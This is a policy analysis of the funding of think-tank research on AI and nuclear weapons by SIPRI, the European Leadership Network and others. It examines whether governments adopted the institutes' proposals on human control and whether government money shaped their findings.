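**Carnegie and SIPRI.** The first Carnegie grant began in September 2017 and ran for 30 months. SIPRI won it in a competition, which Carnegie Corporation of New York describes in *Eight Grants to Address Emerging Threats in Nuclear Security*. The foundation chose eight projects from 50 proposals and gave them more than $3 million in total. Its reviewers included over a dozen experts from government, industry and universities. The foundation favoured projects that combined technical and policy knowledge, involved several institutions and included people early in their careers.

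Carnegie had a method in mind, and it also wanted to know how new technology could increase the risk of nuclear war. It described SIPRI's project as a study of how machine learning and autonomy could lead to "a new type of arms race", a term Boulanin and colleagues later chose to avoid. When SIPRI announced the award, it said it would look at nine nuclear-armed states, but the final report left out Israel.

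The second grant, from September 2024, runs for two years. Carnegie said SIPRI would examine how AI in conventional forces might create pressure to use nuclear weapons, and would produce a "menu" of measures to reduce the danger. SIPRI's June 2025 paper and September 2025 workshop covered the same subject. The amount is in Carnegie's list of 2024 grants.

Both grants were small for SIPRI. Spread over its 30 months, the first came to about 2 per cent of the institute's yearly income, and the second comes to about the same. They mattered more to the researchers on the project, because such a grant can pay for most of the time they spend on a subject.

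**Governments and SIPRI's other AI work.** Canada's grant is the clearest case of a defence ministry paying for SIPRI's work on AI. It ran from January 2025 to March 2026, according to the Government of Canada's record, *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*. The grant probably supported Boulanin and Netta Goussac's 2026 paper on that subject. The money came from a programme for research relevant to Canada's defence minister and armed forces, whose stated aims include improving public debate and helping the defence department anticipate new threats.

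Germany's grant is more directly related to nuclear weapons, but its contribution to the AI papers is harder to measure. The German foreign ministry gave SIPRI SEK 4.3 million in 2023, before SIPRI published the two papers. The ministry also funds other SIPRI research, such as work on the spread of missile technology, so its total funding for any year would be a poor measure of what the AI papers cost.

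SIPRI's 2023 donor list may understate how much the institute received from the EU that year. The list shows SEK 2.9 million from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, SIPRI's partner in the EU-supported programme on civilian AI. Some of that may be EU money that the UN office passed on.

The State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance supported Saltini's P5 study, according to the project page. The bureau works on American arms control policy, so it had an obvious interest in learning how China, France, Russia and Britain viewed AI in nuclear command. It was also part of one of the five governments the study examined, which a Chinese or Russian specialist would have had reason to consider when deciding how openly to speak at the workshops.

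The missing amount is not in the charity register. The register's financial record for the network begins with the year to February 2025, but the report came out in November 2023. The £386,096 in government grants is therefore from a later period and does not show what the P5 study cost.

The funding for Firebreaks is unclear for another reason. Carnegie supports the project, but its descriptions of its grants to the network do not include Firebreaks, and the list of amounts stops at 2023. The money may have come after that, or it may have gone to one of the two American partners.

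### A field with one main foundation

Carnegie Corporation of New York supports a large part of this research in Europe. In the 2017 competition it also gave the Royal United Services Institute $430,000 to study, with the James Martin Center, how precise conventional weapons could affect nuclear decisions. In 2024 it made grants to SIPRI, IISS and the London institute Chatham House. It has continued to seek new work on AI, and its *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) announced seven grants for research on nuclear risk and new technology, including AI.

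In January 2026, Carnegie Corporation of New York (2026) announced a further $8.2 million for 20 organisations to work on several subjects, including AI. Carnegie also leads a group of funders that promised $10.2 million for nuclear expertise, as reported in Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025).

MacArthur's departure makes Carnegie's choices more important. MacArthur put over $30 million into its final round of nuclear grants between 2020 and 2023. An institute that wants to study AI and nuclear weapons without government money now has fewer places to apply, and Carnegie, the largest of them, has already made new technology a priority. Whatever its effect on researchers' conclusions, this probably helps explain why so many institutes took up the same question at about the same time.

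The competition also gives the institutes a reason to present AI as a serious nuclear danger, since a proposal that expected little risk would be less likely to win. Reviewers from outside the foundation may limit this problem, but they cannot remove it if the competition asks for research on emerging threats.

### How much each institute discloses

SIPRI discloses the most. It publishes audited accounts, which divide project income by type of funder, and lists of individual donors with amounts. Some of the older lists include even small sums. One that appears to cover 2017 includes €500 from NATO and £47 from an Oxford college. The next, probably for 2018, includes SEK 3,505 from the Swedish arms company Saab.

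The main weakness is that the lists do not connect donors with projects. They record $143,046 from the US State Department in one year and $112,214 in the next, for example, but not what the money was for. The older lists also mix many currencies, so totals take a lot of work to calculate. The 2023 list uses only kronor but combines some donors, and its amounts do not match the income in the accounts.

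The European Leadership Network names its funders, and its report on the P5 disclosed the State Department's support. But its funders page does not show how much each one gave. A reader can find the total given by governments in the charity register, but must search the foundations' own records to find what each foundation gave. The network also filed its accounts for the year to February 2025 nearly two months late.

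IISS is also a charity, so it has to publish yearly accounts. But the extent of Bahrain's support became widely known only through a leak, which suggests that a reader of the accounts at the time could not easily have worked it out.

For individual studies, the funders' records are often more useful than the institutes' own. Carnegie publishes the purpose, length and amount of its grants, though sometimes across two pages. Canada's government publishes them together, even for a grant as small as C$50,000. These details are missing for two of the studies closest to nuclear policy, the one supported by the State Department and the one funded by Germany's foreign ministry. Each institute could fix this by printing the grant amount next to the funder's name in the funded report.

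## Have governments adopted what the institutes proposed?

Governments have widely endorsed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which the institutes also support. But France and Britain call this their long-standing policy, so the institutes probably didn't persuade them. China and the United States took up a hotline for AI incidents in September 2026, a year after SIPRI suggested one. The European Leadership Network's proposed moratorium on high-risk models has had no comparable success.

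### What would count as influence

The best evidence that a government adopted an institute's proposal would be a statement from an official crediting a report with changing a policy. Records that officials attended a briefing or cited a report are weaker evidence, because they show only that officials knew of the work. Similar wording in a report and a government policy is weaker still, since both may have taken the phrase from an older government document.

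A report cannot have caused a promise that governments made before its researchers began work. A later promise doesn't prove that the report had influence, because the government that made it may never have read the report.

### The official texts

The table compares the main official texts and meetings with the institute proposals they most resemble. None of the texts is a treaty. The details in the first three rows come mainly from the March 2025 paper by Su and colleagues.

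| Date | Text or meeting | What it promises or asks | Who stayed out | Closest institute proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Working paper by France, Britain and the United States | Human control over all actions critical to a nuclear decision | The other six nuclear-armed states were not authors | SIPRI, 2020: governments should explain how they keep human control |
| September 2024 | REAIM blueprint, Seoul | The same promise | China and four other nuclear-armed states | European Leadership Network, 2023: talks on keeping human control |
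| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement, Lima | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Only China and the United States took part | European Leadership Network, 2023: American talks with China and Russia |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly resolution | Human control of nuclear command systems, and published national policies | No nuclear-armed state voted in favour | SIPRI, 2025: national statements on AI and nuclear weapons |
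| May 2026 | Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference | Nothing, because it ended without an agreed document | Russia opposed the draft wording on AI | Saltini, 2025: put AI on the treaty's agenda |
| September 2026 | Trump–Xi summit, Washington | A hotline for AI incidents and further technical talks | Only China and the United States took part | SIPRI, 2025: hotlines for AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting, Shenzhen | By the American account, human involvement in military decisions made with AI | Only China and the United States took part | SIPRI, 2025: a declaration on human control, though only for nuclear decisions |
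| December 2026 | Review conference of the nuclear ban treaty | A call for nuclear-armed states to keep human control of their weapons | All nine nuclear-armed states | SIPRI, 2025: a declaration on human control |

### Where the promise of human control came from

The principle that humans should authorise any use of nuclear weapons predates SIPRI's first essays on AI and nuclear weapons, published in 2019. American officials had already said that they did not foresee any use of nuclear weapons without human authorisation. SIPRI's 2020 report described opposition to automated launches as already shared by nuclear-armed states.

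In July 2022 France, Britain and the United States submitted a joint paper to that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They also promised procedures that would give leaders enough time to gather information and consider their options in a crisis. This second promise addresses the fear of rushed decisions that recurs in SIPRI's work, though it does not mention AI.

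The United States included the first promise in the February 2023 draft of a declaration on military AI, then removed it before opening the declaration to other countries that November. An American official explained that talks with allies had shown the subject needed "much more discussion". By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the version without the promise. The blueprint from the September 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul repeated the promise word for word. More than 60 countries supported the blueprint, including France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States. China attended the summit but did not endorse the text.

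The European Leadership Network's report came out in November 2023, too late to have inspired the 2022 paper. SIPRI's 2020 report could have reached the 2022 paper's drafters, but they also had their own governments' policies to draw on, and the paper's promise is close enough to those policies that they are sufficient to explain it.

The Biden–Xi statement is more interesting because China had not joined the earlier texts. Each government published its own account of the meeting rather than a joint document. In a study funded by the State Department, Saltini had recommended that American officials discuss human control with China. However, Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* reports that the statement took more than a year to negotiate, so negotiations must have begun by about the time the study appeared. The study's workshops took place earlier and might have given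 American officials useful information about Chinese views, but no public record shows that they did.

Asialink also gives two reasons why such an obvious promise took so long. Chinese officials tend to distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and an agreement with Washington would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow, because Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere.

The Lima statement is also a narrower commitment than the 2022 paper. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the 2022 paper also covers actions that inform the decision. Suppose software assesses an incoming attack, ranks three responses and shows them to a president, who picks the first. This would satisfy the Lima statement because a person made the decision. It would satisfy the 2022 paper only if people were sufficiently involved in the assessment and ranking, the steps that worry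 the institutes most.

Governments have not explained in much detail what they mean by "meaningful control", "human judgement" or "human control", so the principle they share settles little. SIPRI (2026) compared China, India and the United States, looking for the points at which each might be applying these terms. Official positions were unclear, so it had to rely partly on technical journals, media and industry reports.

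### The General Assembly vote

The UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), went further than the earlier promises. Adopted on 1 December, it demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies saying that these systems will not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. It also asks them to voluntarily tell other states how they carry out those policies.

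The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

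The United States, Britain and France, which wrote the 2022 promise, voted against a resolution on the same principle. The resolution quotes the promise with approval but attributes it only to France and Britain. The three countries may have disliked the resolution's demand for published policies or its repeated references to eliminating nuclear weapons, neither of which is in the promise. Their votes therefore don't show that they want machines to make nuclear decisions.

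The American position also had a broader motive. The US delegation opposed a separate resolution on military AI, warning against "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the US vote on nuclear command as consistent with that outlook.

Parts of the resolution read much like an institute's report, with mentions of hallucinations, hacking, automation bias and shorter time for decisions. But the resolution applies automation bias to training data and the design of algorithms, not to the people who use them, so if the drafters took the idea from a specialist report, they did not follow it closely. The resolution cites declarations by states and earlier UN documents, but no institute.

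The draft resolution's request for national policies is closer to what SIPRI proposed in 2020 and again in October 2025. The draft is dated 16 October 2025, too close to SIPRI's second report for the order to be much evidence of influence. The United Nations catalogue lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico as the draft's authors. None of them has nuclear weapons, so they would not have to write the policies they requested.

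The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda again for 2026.

### The treaty conferences of 2026

The Non-Proliferation Treaty conference came closer to agreement on AI than its result suggests. Proposals for human control of nuclear command at first had unusually broad support, according to Sethi and Samudra (2026). The first draft of the outcome document included human control and mentioned the entanglement of conventional and strategic forces, a danger SIPRI had stressed since 2020. South Asia Monitor's *Slow Drift Towards Catastrophe* reports that the final draft omitted both and said only that discussions of the risks from new technology should continue.

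Only Russia had opposed the wording on AI in nuclear command in earlier drafts, according to InDepthNews. The conference works by consensus, so one country could block it. The General Assembly had adopted the resolution despite nine votes against.

Even the weaker text failed, and the main dispute was about Iran, not AI. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that American diplomats insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and that Iran refused. Iran also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* notes that this was the third review conference in a row to end without agreement.

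Saltini had asked the EU in 2025 to press for AI to be on the conference's agenda. Delegates did discuss AI, but that doesn't show the proposal had any effect. France, Britain and the United States had already raised human control at the previous conference, so the subject might well have come up without the EU's help.

The parties to another treaty, which bans nuclear weapons completely, agreed more easily. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, its 75 members called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, and warned about AI in nuclear command. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report. Another 26 countries that had signed but not ratified the treaty attended, as did 46 observers. The declaration is evidence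 that many governments want nuclear-armed states to promise human control, but it doesn't bind those states.

### Briefings, citations and credit

The institutes reached officials. The EU's diplomatic service gave permission to republish the 2025 brief that Saltini had written for an EU seminar, so the EU knew what the brief recommended. SIPRI presented its work on escalation to officials in January 2026. Germany's foreign ministry funded two SIPRI papers, and presumably someone there read them.

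None of this shows that a government changed its position. A foreign ministry may hold a seminar to learn about a subject or to get expert support for something it has already decided to do. Telling these apart requires knowing what the officials thought beforehand, which is rarely public.

Citations of the institutes' work are easy to find outside governments. The Future of Life Institute, an American advocacy group, recommends SIPRI's 2020 report to readers who want a detailed treatment of AI in nuclear command. The research could plausibly reach officials this way, since advocates often pass on research in a shorter form, but the recommendation itself is evidence only of what advocates read.

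No official appears to have publicly credited SIPRI, the European Leadership Network or IISS with any of the texts in the table. Egypt's delegate thanked Mexico for leading the work on the 2025 resolution, according to a United Nations transcript. Diplomats often thank one another but seldom thank the people who write background papers, so this does not prove that the institutes had no effect. Without such credit, however, the public case for their influence rests on similar wording and some briefings.

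### What happened to the moratorium

None of the official texts in the table includes the moratorium that Saltini proposed in 2023. They set out what must remain under human control, but they don't bar governments from installing particular models, as a moratorium would. The 2025 resolution even assumes that some nuclear command systems will contain AI, since it demands human control over systems that "integrate artificial intelligence technology".

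A government could therefore use an opaque language model to help draft a president's options and still claim to keep the promise of human control. Saltini's proposal would have ruled this out if the model were high-risk.

Su and colleagues proposed something in between, asking governments to set red lines for both the extent and the type of AI in nuclear systems. They observed in March 2025 that no international framework dealt specifically with AI and nuclear weapons, and that official discussion had focused on keeping a human in the loop. A red line on type could work much like a moratorium, but governments haven't agreed to either.

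It is less clear whether governments rejected the moratorium or never seriously considered it, because there is no public record of the P5 debating it. Some of them may be keeping large models out of nuclear command anyway because the models are unreliable, but secrecy would hide such a decision. States could not agree on the much milder wording at the 2026 treaty conference, which suggests that a formal moratorium has little chance for now. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that the conference failed to address AI and nuclear weapons at all.

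### The American and Chinese summits of 2026

China and the United States have made more progress in talks with each other than at the UN. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington on 24 September. The September summit gave priority to a hotline for reporting AI incidents and set a November deadline for a technical dialogue, according to *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI*, a SIPRI essay that Lora Saalman and Fei Su published on 5 November.

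Saalman and Su see two improvements on the Biden years. Biden and Xi had discussed AI on the sidelines of Asia-Pacific economic meetings, whereas the 2026 summits were dedicated visits. In September Xi went straight to Washington even though the UN General Assembly was in session in New York, which they read as a sign of how much he valued direct talks. Trade officials and company executives were also prominent in 2026, whereas foreign ministry and State Department officials had dominated the earlier meetings. Saalman and Su think this change let the two sides discuss more concrete measures on AI.

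That is probably right for commercial AI. The advantage is less clear for nuclear risk, because trade officials and chip executives know little about how a country commands its missiles. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons came from one of the earlier meetings, which foreign ministry and State Department officials dominated.

The hotline resembles an option in SIPRI's October 2025 report, but the idea had other supporters. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, a scholar at Tsinghua University proposed communication channels for AI incidents and warned that a government could mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. Governments have used hotlines for other crises since the cold war. In SIPRI's Murmansk scenario, an ally's lost drone alarms Russia. A hotline would help if the country that lost the drone knew about it and called in time. It is unclear whether China and the United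 States intend their hotline for military incidents.

Experts outside the institutes made different proposals for the talks. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, suggested extending the agreement on human control to other nuclear powers, including Britain. That would be a step towards the declaration by all nuclear-armed states that SIPRI proposed in 2025. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted China and the United States to discuss losing control of advanced AI models and how to slow the models' development.

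Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, after the SIPRI essay came out. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and according to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

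If Bessent's account is accurate, the promise is broader than Biden and Xi's, because it would also cover conventional weapons, where SIPRI's researchers see much of the danger. But "involved" could mean as little as an officer approving a target within seconds, and without a written text neither government has to say what it meant by the word.

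## Did ties to governments shape the findings?

Funders clearly helped decide what the institutes studied, but there is much less evidence that they changed the conclusions. The European Leadership Network received US State Department funding and then proposed a moratorium that went further than American policy. Its report was, however, less critical of American nuclear forces than SIPRI's 2020 study, which a private foundation funded, though the difference has several possible explanations.

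Government ties could influence an institute's findings in four ways. A funder might choose the subject, push researchers towards certain recommendations, or make them reluctant to mention something. Ties to one government might also discourage experts from rival countries from sharing their views with the researchers.

### The Egeland and Pelopidas study

In December 2022 Egeland and Pelopidas, two researchers at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, published *No such thing as a free donation?*, a study of who pays for research on nuclear weapons policy. They summarised it for general readers in *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*. They were testing Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka's idea that institutes supporting the existing nuclear order get money and political attention, while those that challenge it do not.

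One study examined which funders were acknowledged by 45 of the world's top-ranked think tanks on foreign affairs and national security. All 45 had received money from companies that make nuclear weapons, governments whose security strategies explicitly rely on nuclear deterrence, or both. Funders who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons gave very little by comparison.

Egeland and Pelopidas then interviewed think-tank analysts and grant managers. Outright censorship was rare, although one analyst said a major funder had stepped in and ended an entire project. Most of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves, and several feared that bold proposals, especially for disarmament, would scare off funders. Egeland and Pelopidas thought funders had the most influence through deciding which questions get attention and which institutes prosper, even if they never comment on a draft.

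Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) includes an interviewee who had worked at an institute that went bankrupt when a government suddenly withdrew its money. The country had no nuclear weapons but relied on an ally's, and the interviewee was sure the government withdrew the money because of the institute's critical work on deterrence. This is one former employee's account, and the government might have explained its decision differently.

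An important weakness of the study is that it has no comparison group. All 45 institutes took the money, so Egeland and Pelopidas cannot tell from their funding data what difference it made. Their evidence for that comes from the interviews, and people with complaints may have been more willing to talk. They also put a small grant from a foreign ministry in the same category as a large one from a missile manufacturer, and most institutes do not disclose the amounts.

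No one appears to have published a rebuttal of the study, but Egeland and Pelopidas anticipated some objections. They accepted that some of the institutes got only a small part of their budgets from such funders, and that close relations with a government can help researchers answer certain questions. They also said they valued and relied on the work of many of the 45. Their main concern was the effect on the field as a whole.

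The Responsible Statecraft article ends with much harsher advice, which it attributes to them. It says people should treat institutes that accept large donations from interested parties as public relations operations, which is hard to reconcile with relying on the institutes' research. The magazine belongs to the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that wants the United States to use military force less. Pelopidas also took part in a panel recorded in the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025). An earlier Responsible Statecraft article (2021) was more careful, acknowledging that its research on funding did not prove influence.

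Egeland and Pelopidas's own programme refuses money from organisations with a stake in nuclear weapons and from anti-nuclear activists. The European Research Council, an EU body, paid for their work. Most EU governments belong to NATO and so rely on nuclear deterrence, but the council awards grants on scientific merit and has no nuclear policy to defend. This suggests how a funder chooses projects may matter as much as where its money comes from.

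SIPRI and the European Leadership Network both meet the study's criterion, but so would almost any comparable institute. Judging whether the money affected their work on AI therefore requires looking at the details of each case.

### Who chose the subject?

SIPRI's work on civilian AI is the best example of an institute's conclusions matching its funder's priorities. According to SIPRI, the Council of the European Union, which consists of ministers from the member governments, decided in November 2022 to fund SIPRI's joint programme with the UN. The programme's purpose was to promote "responsible innovation" in AI. In 2025 Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink recommended responsible innovation for every risk they discussed, including loss of control, for which it is not an obvious remedy.

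The remedy was therefore part of the programme before the research began. But SIPRI had published a report on responsible AI research two years before the EU decision, so the ministers may have paid it to develop an idea it already held. Even so, a researcher who concluded that governments should ban some kinds of civilian AI would have had trouble fitting that into the programme.

The funders of the nuclear studies also had preferences, and Carnegie's predated its interest in AI. Open Philanthropy (2014), a grant-making organisation, published notes from a conversation about Carnegie's nuclear programme. According to these notes, Carnegie funded policy-relevant research, track-2 diplomacy and training, but not direct political advocacy, so an institute that wanted to campaign to abolish nuclear weapons would have needed another funder.

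Carnegie's choice of subject did not determine SIPRI's findings, since SIPRI's first team avoided the term "arms race" that Carnegie had used for its project.

### Two reports on similar questions

SIPRI's 2020 report and the European Leadership Network's 2023 report both examined how AI could affect nuclear decisions and what governments should do about it. The first received money from a private American foundation and the second from the American government, so comparing them might show whether government money made researchers more cautious.

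The comparison is a poor test of the effect of government ties because the reports differ in other ways. Between the two reports, Russia invaded Ukraine and large language models became widely used. SIPRI's report is much longer and has five authors, who came from China, France, Russia, Sweden and the United States, while Saltini wrote the network's report alone. SIPRI also received government money, since Sweden paid many of its running costs. The reports are also not fully independent of each other. Saltini cites SIPRI's report and thanks Wilfred Wan, who now directs SIPRI's programme on weapons of mass destruction, for commenting on early drafts.

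| | Boulanin and colleagues, 2020 | Saltini, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Project funder | Carnegie Corporation | US State Department |
| American nuclear forces | Criticism of new weapons and high alert | Mostly a description in official American terms |
| NATO nuclear sharing | No chapter or section on it | Not mentioned in the main text |
| No-first-use promises | Favoured for all nuclear-armed states | Described but not recommended |
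| Lower alert levels | Favoured for Russia and the United States | Not proposed |
| Cuts in nuclear arsenals | Not among the final recommendations | Not proposed |
| Limits on AI | No machine learning in the most critical systems until it can be tested | A moratorium on high-risk models where failure would do most harm |

SIPRI's report is blunter about the United States. Dan Smith, then the institute's director, wrote in the preface that the American administration had become disenchanted with institutions the United States had helped to create. He counted this among the causes of a worsening strategic climate, along with the rise of China and Russia's return as a great power. Boulanin and colleagues cited new American low-yield warheads and new Russian weapons as signs that the will for arms control was fading. They also warned that keeping nuclear weapons on high alert made both countries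 much more likely to use them, by accident or deliberately.

Saltini describes the American nuclear posture mostly by quoting official documents, which emphasise deterrence and the protection of allies. By contrast, the passages on China and Russia include outsiders' suspicions. Saltini reports warnings that China might be moving to launch on warning, and says some Western officials believe Russia might use a nuclear weapon early in a war. The main text does not mention that the United States keeps some of its missiles ready to launch on warning.

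That omission is the strongest sign of possible bias in the report. It also matters to the subject, because alert levels affect how long officers have to catch an AI error. But Saltini doesn't mention Russia's high alert either. A writer trying to please the State Department would have had little reason to leave that out, except that mentioning it might have drawn attention to the other country's alert level.

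State Department funding may not explain all of the report's praise for the United States. Saltini writes that the United States has been more open about its military and nuclear strategies than Russia or China. SIPRI's team reached a similar view without State Department money for its project, and called a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons a useful model for other countries.

Under NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangement, the United States keeps nuclear bombs in several European countries, whose pilots would drop some of them in a war. The arrangement is relevant to AI because the same aircraft can carry conventional bombs, so an enemy's software could misclassify a conventional mission as a nuclear one. Saltini's main text doesn't discuss nuclear sharing, and no heading in SIPRI's report refers to it.

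Both reports go through the nuclear-armed states one by one, and the countries that host the bombs are not on that list. This is a simpler explanation for their omission than funding from Germany, which hosts some of the bombs and has funded both institutes.

Neither report's recommendations for dealing with AI included smaller arsenals. SIPRI's report came closer, because it supported universal no-first-use promises and lower alert levels in a list of existing options in its conclusions. However, these proposals, the most ambitious in the report, do not appear in the executive summary or in the headings of the four final recommendations, which concern awareness, transparency, cooperation and limits on AI.

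Boulanin and colleagues explained their restraint by saying that "political pragmatism" was needed while relations between the nuclear-armed states were so poor. Researchers with foundation money therefore also played down proposals that governments were likely to reject. The wish to be useful to officials may have had more effect than who funded the work, which fits Craig and Ruzicka's idea that supporting the existing order brings political attention as well as money.

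The network's report leaves out disarmament, which is more surprising because the network began as a disarmament project. But the network had widened its aims before this study, so the State Department's grant cannot fully explain the omission.

Two of Saltini's smaller points closely match American policy. Saltini suggested discussing AI in Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, an American-led initiative, and noted that thresholds for high-risk AI would be in line with President Biden's executive order on AI. But SIPRI's researchers recommended the same initiative in 2025, in a report that Germany funded. The initiative was worth suggesting on its merits because it was one of the few existing forums that included nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

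### Did the moratorium go beyond American policy?

The moratorium Saltini proposed is the best evidence that the findings did not simply follow government policy. American policy kept people in control of decisions on nuclear use but allowed AI to inform or advise them. Saltini wanted to keep large models out of the most dangerous parts of nuclear command altogether, even under human supervision.

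The moratorium would have restricted uses of AI that American planners wanted. In her own survey of American documents, Saltini found that officials were interested in advanced decision support for nuclear command and in using AI to improve targeting. Much of that work is high-impact under Saltini's framework, so a large model that did it would have been an obvious candidate for the moratorium.

The timing also counts against the idea that Saltini was repeating the government's position. The report came out in the same month that American diplomats opened their declaration on military AI without a promise of human control over nuclear weapons. The State Department had funded the report, which called for stricter limits than its diplomats were accepting.

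But officials within a government can disagree. The money came from the bureau that handles arms control, and officials there may have wanted tighter limits than the Pentagon did. A government can also pay an outside institute to air an idea it isn't ready to propose itself. The moratorium would have applied to China and Russia too, so the United States would not have given up anything alone. No public record shows what the bureau thought of the proposal, or whether its officials saw a draft.

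The funder could also easily tolerate the proposal, because nothing obliged Washington to adopt it. A detailed criticism of American missiles on high alert might have been more awkward for the funder. The report's other main proposals, such as talks with China and Russia on human control, were much closer to what American officials already wanted.

The moratorium makes it unlikely that the State Department dictated the recommendations. Researchers could still have felt less free to criticise their funder's weapons than to criticise a technology.

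### The institutes' rules on independence

SIPRI's governing board approved written rules for deciding which money to accept, the *Policy on ethical Due Diligence on financial sponsorship*, in May 2016. The institute must avoid donors who try to steer research results, want it to support an agenda it doesn't share, or expect too much endorsement in return. It should also avoid money that would drive its agenda and compromise its independence, even if the donor doesn't intend that.

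The last rule reflects an unusual insight, that even a well-meaning donor can distort research. It is also the hardest to apply, because any large project grant affects what an institute works on, and the policy does not define when that threatens independence.

At SIPRI, a committee of seven senior managers, led by the director, decides on difficult funding cases. They know the institute well, but they also have to find the money for its salaries. The committee meets only when a case arises and reports its minutes to the board and the staff, so readers outside SIPRI cannot easily find out how often it has turned money down. Chatham House's *Principles of independent research, convening and fundraising* require its managers to report to its council every year on how they have applied the rules and on any cases of concern. A regular report makes it harder to overlook a problem that nobody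 has formally raised.

SIPRI says that its research is independent and that it refuses money from anyone who tries to influence the results. That policy addresses open interference by funders, the rarest problem in Egeland and Pelopidas's study, but it would not stop a researcher from quietly leaving out a criticism. SIPRI's losses after Sweden's cuts show why a researcher might be tempted to do so, though there is no public evidence that the cuts were a response to its publications.

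In the 2020 report, SIPRI's governing board says that it isn't responsible for the views in the institute's publications, and Boulanin and colleagues take full responsibility for the views in theirs. These disclaimers show who is responsible for any errors, but not how the researchers chose their questions or what they left out.

The European Leadership Network has a similar legal duty. Its objects, registered with the Charity Commission, require its activities to be balanced and to maintain its commitment to impartiality. Someone could use this duty as grounds to complain about open partisanship, but it would be much harder to show that a study had breached it by criticising China's nuclear posture more than America's.

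### Sweden joins NATO

In March 2024, Sweden, SIPRI's founder and largest funder, joined NATO, an alliance that relies on nuclear weapons. SIPRI's eight-member board in 2020 included a Russian, Vladimir Baranovsky. The board listed in SIPRI's review of 2025 also has eight members. None is Russian, and members from Egypt, Ghana and Singapore have joined since 2020.

Neither list explains why Baranovsky left, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine could have made his position difficult whatever Sweden did. Both lists also include four members from NATO countries, if Patricia Lewis, who is listed under both Ireland and the United Kingdom, counts as British. A Norwegian had left, but the Swedish chair now came from a NATO country.

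SIPRI continued to criticise NATO countries. In January 2025 Wan and Gitte du Plessis argued in an essay that recent military developments in the Nordic region, which includes Sweden, might unintentionally blur the line between conventional and nuclear warfare. That June, after Israel and the United States attacked Iran, five SIPRI researchers wrote that Europe should help repair the damage the attacks had done to non-proliferation and international law. The five included Wan and Chernavskikh, who wrote much of SIPRI's recent work on AI and nuclear weapons.

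SIPRI has also kept some contact with experts from rival countries. People from 19 places, including China, Russia and Taiwan, took part in or wrote for its first AI project. People from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states attended the September 2025 workshop, though the states were not named. North Korea was probably one of the two missing, and if so, at least one person from China or Russia attended.

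Chinese views remain well represented in SIPRI's work. Fei Su, who is Chinese, helped write both of the 2025 papers on governing AI in nuclear forces. Su and Lora Saalman were still writing about China's talks with the United States in November 2026. But SIPRI's researchers can read Chinese sources well without having Chinese specialists at their workshops, and SIPRI has published far less about who attended the recent workshops than about who attended the first series.

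### Russia bans the European Leadership Network

The network lost much more when Russia declared it an "undesirable" organisation on 25 March 2025, which made its activities in the country illegal. In *NATO-funded European Leadership Network has been declared undesirable* (2025), the Prosecutor General's Office of the Russian Federation accused the network of promoting NATO expansion and an anti-Russian agenda, and named NATO and the British and Finnish foreign ministries as its funders. NATO and Finland are not on the network's current list of funders, although they may have given money earlier.

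The prosecutors also claimed that the network had set up its group of younger specialists partly to gather information. Members of that group in Russia now have good reason to stay away, because people who remain involved with an undesirable organisation can face up to six years in prison (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

Government funding gave Russia a convenient argument for banning the European Leadership Network, but it probably wasn't the only reason. The EU asylum agency's *Legislation on undesirable organisations and foreign agents* reports that Russia's register of undesirable organisations had 269 entries by October 2025. Russia had added 74 of them since January, including the German Council on Foreign Relations, five days before the network, and the Royal United Services Institute that September. Russia had also banned groups as different as Transparency International and the Andrei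 Sakharov Foundation, so refusing government money might not have protected the network.

Both other institutes regretted the loss of contact. The German council said the decision made international dialogue harder (DGAP, 2025). Rachel Ellehuus, who directs the London institute, pointed out that even the Soviet Union had been committed to dialogue between security experts (RUSI, 2025).

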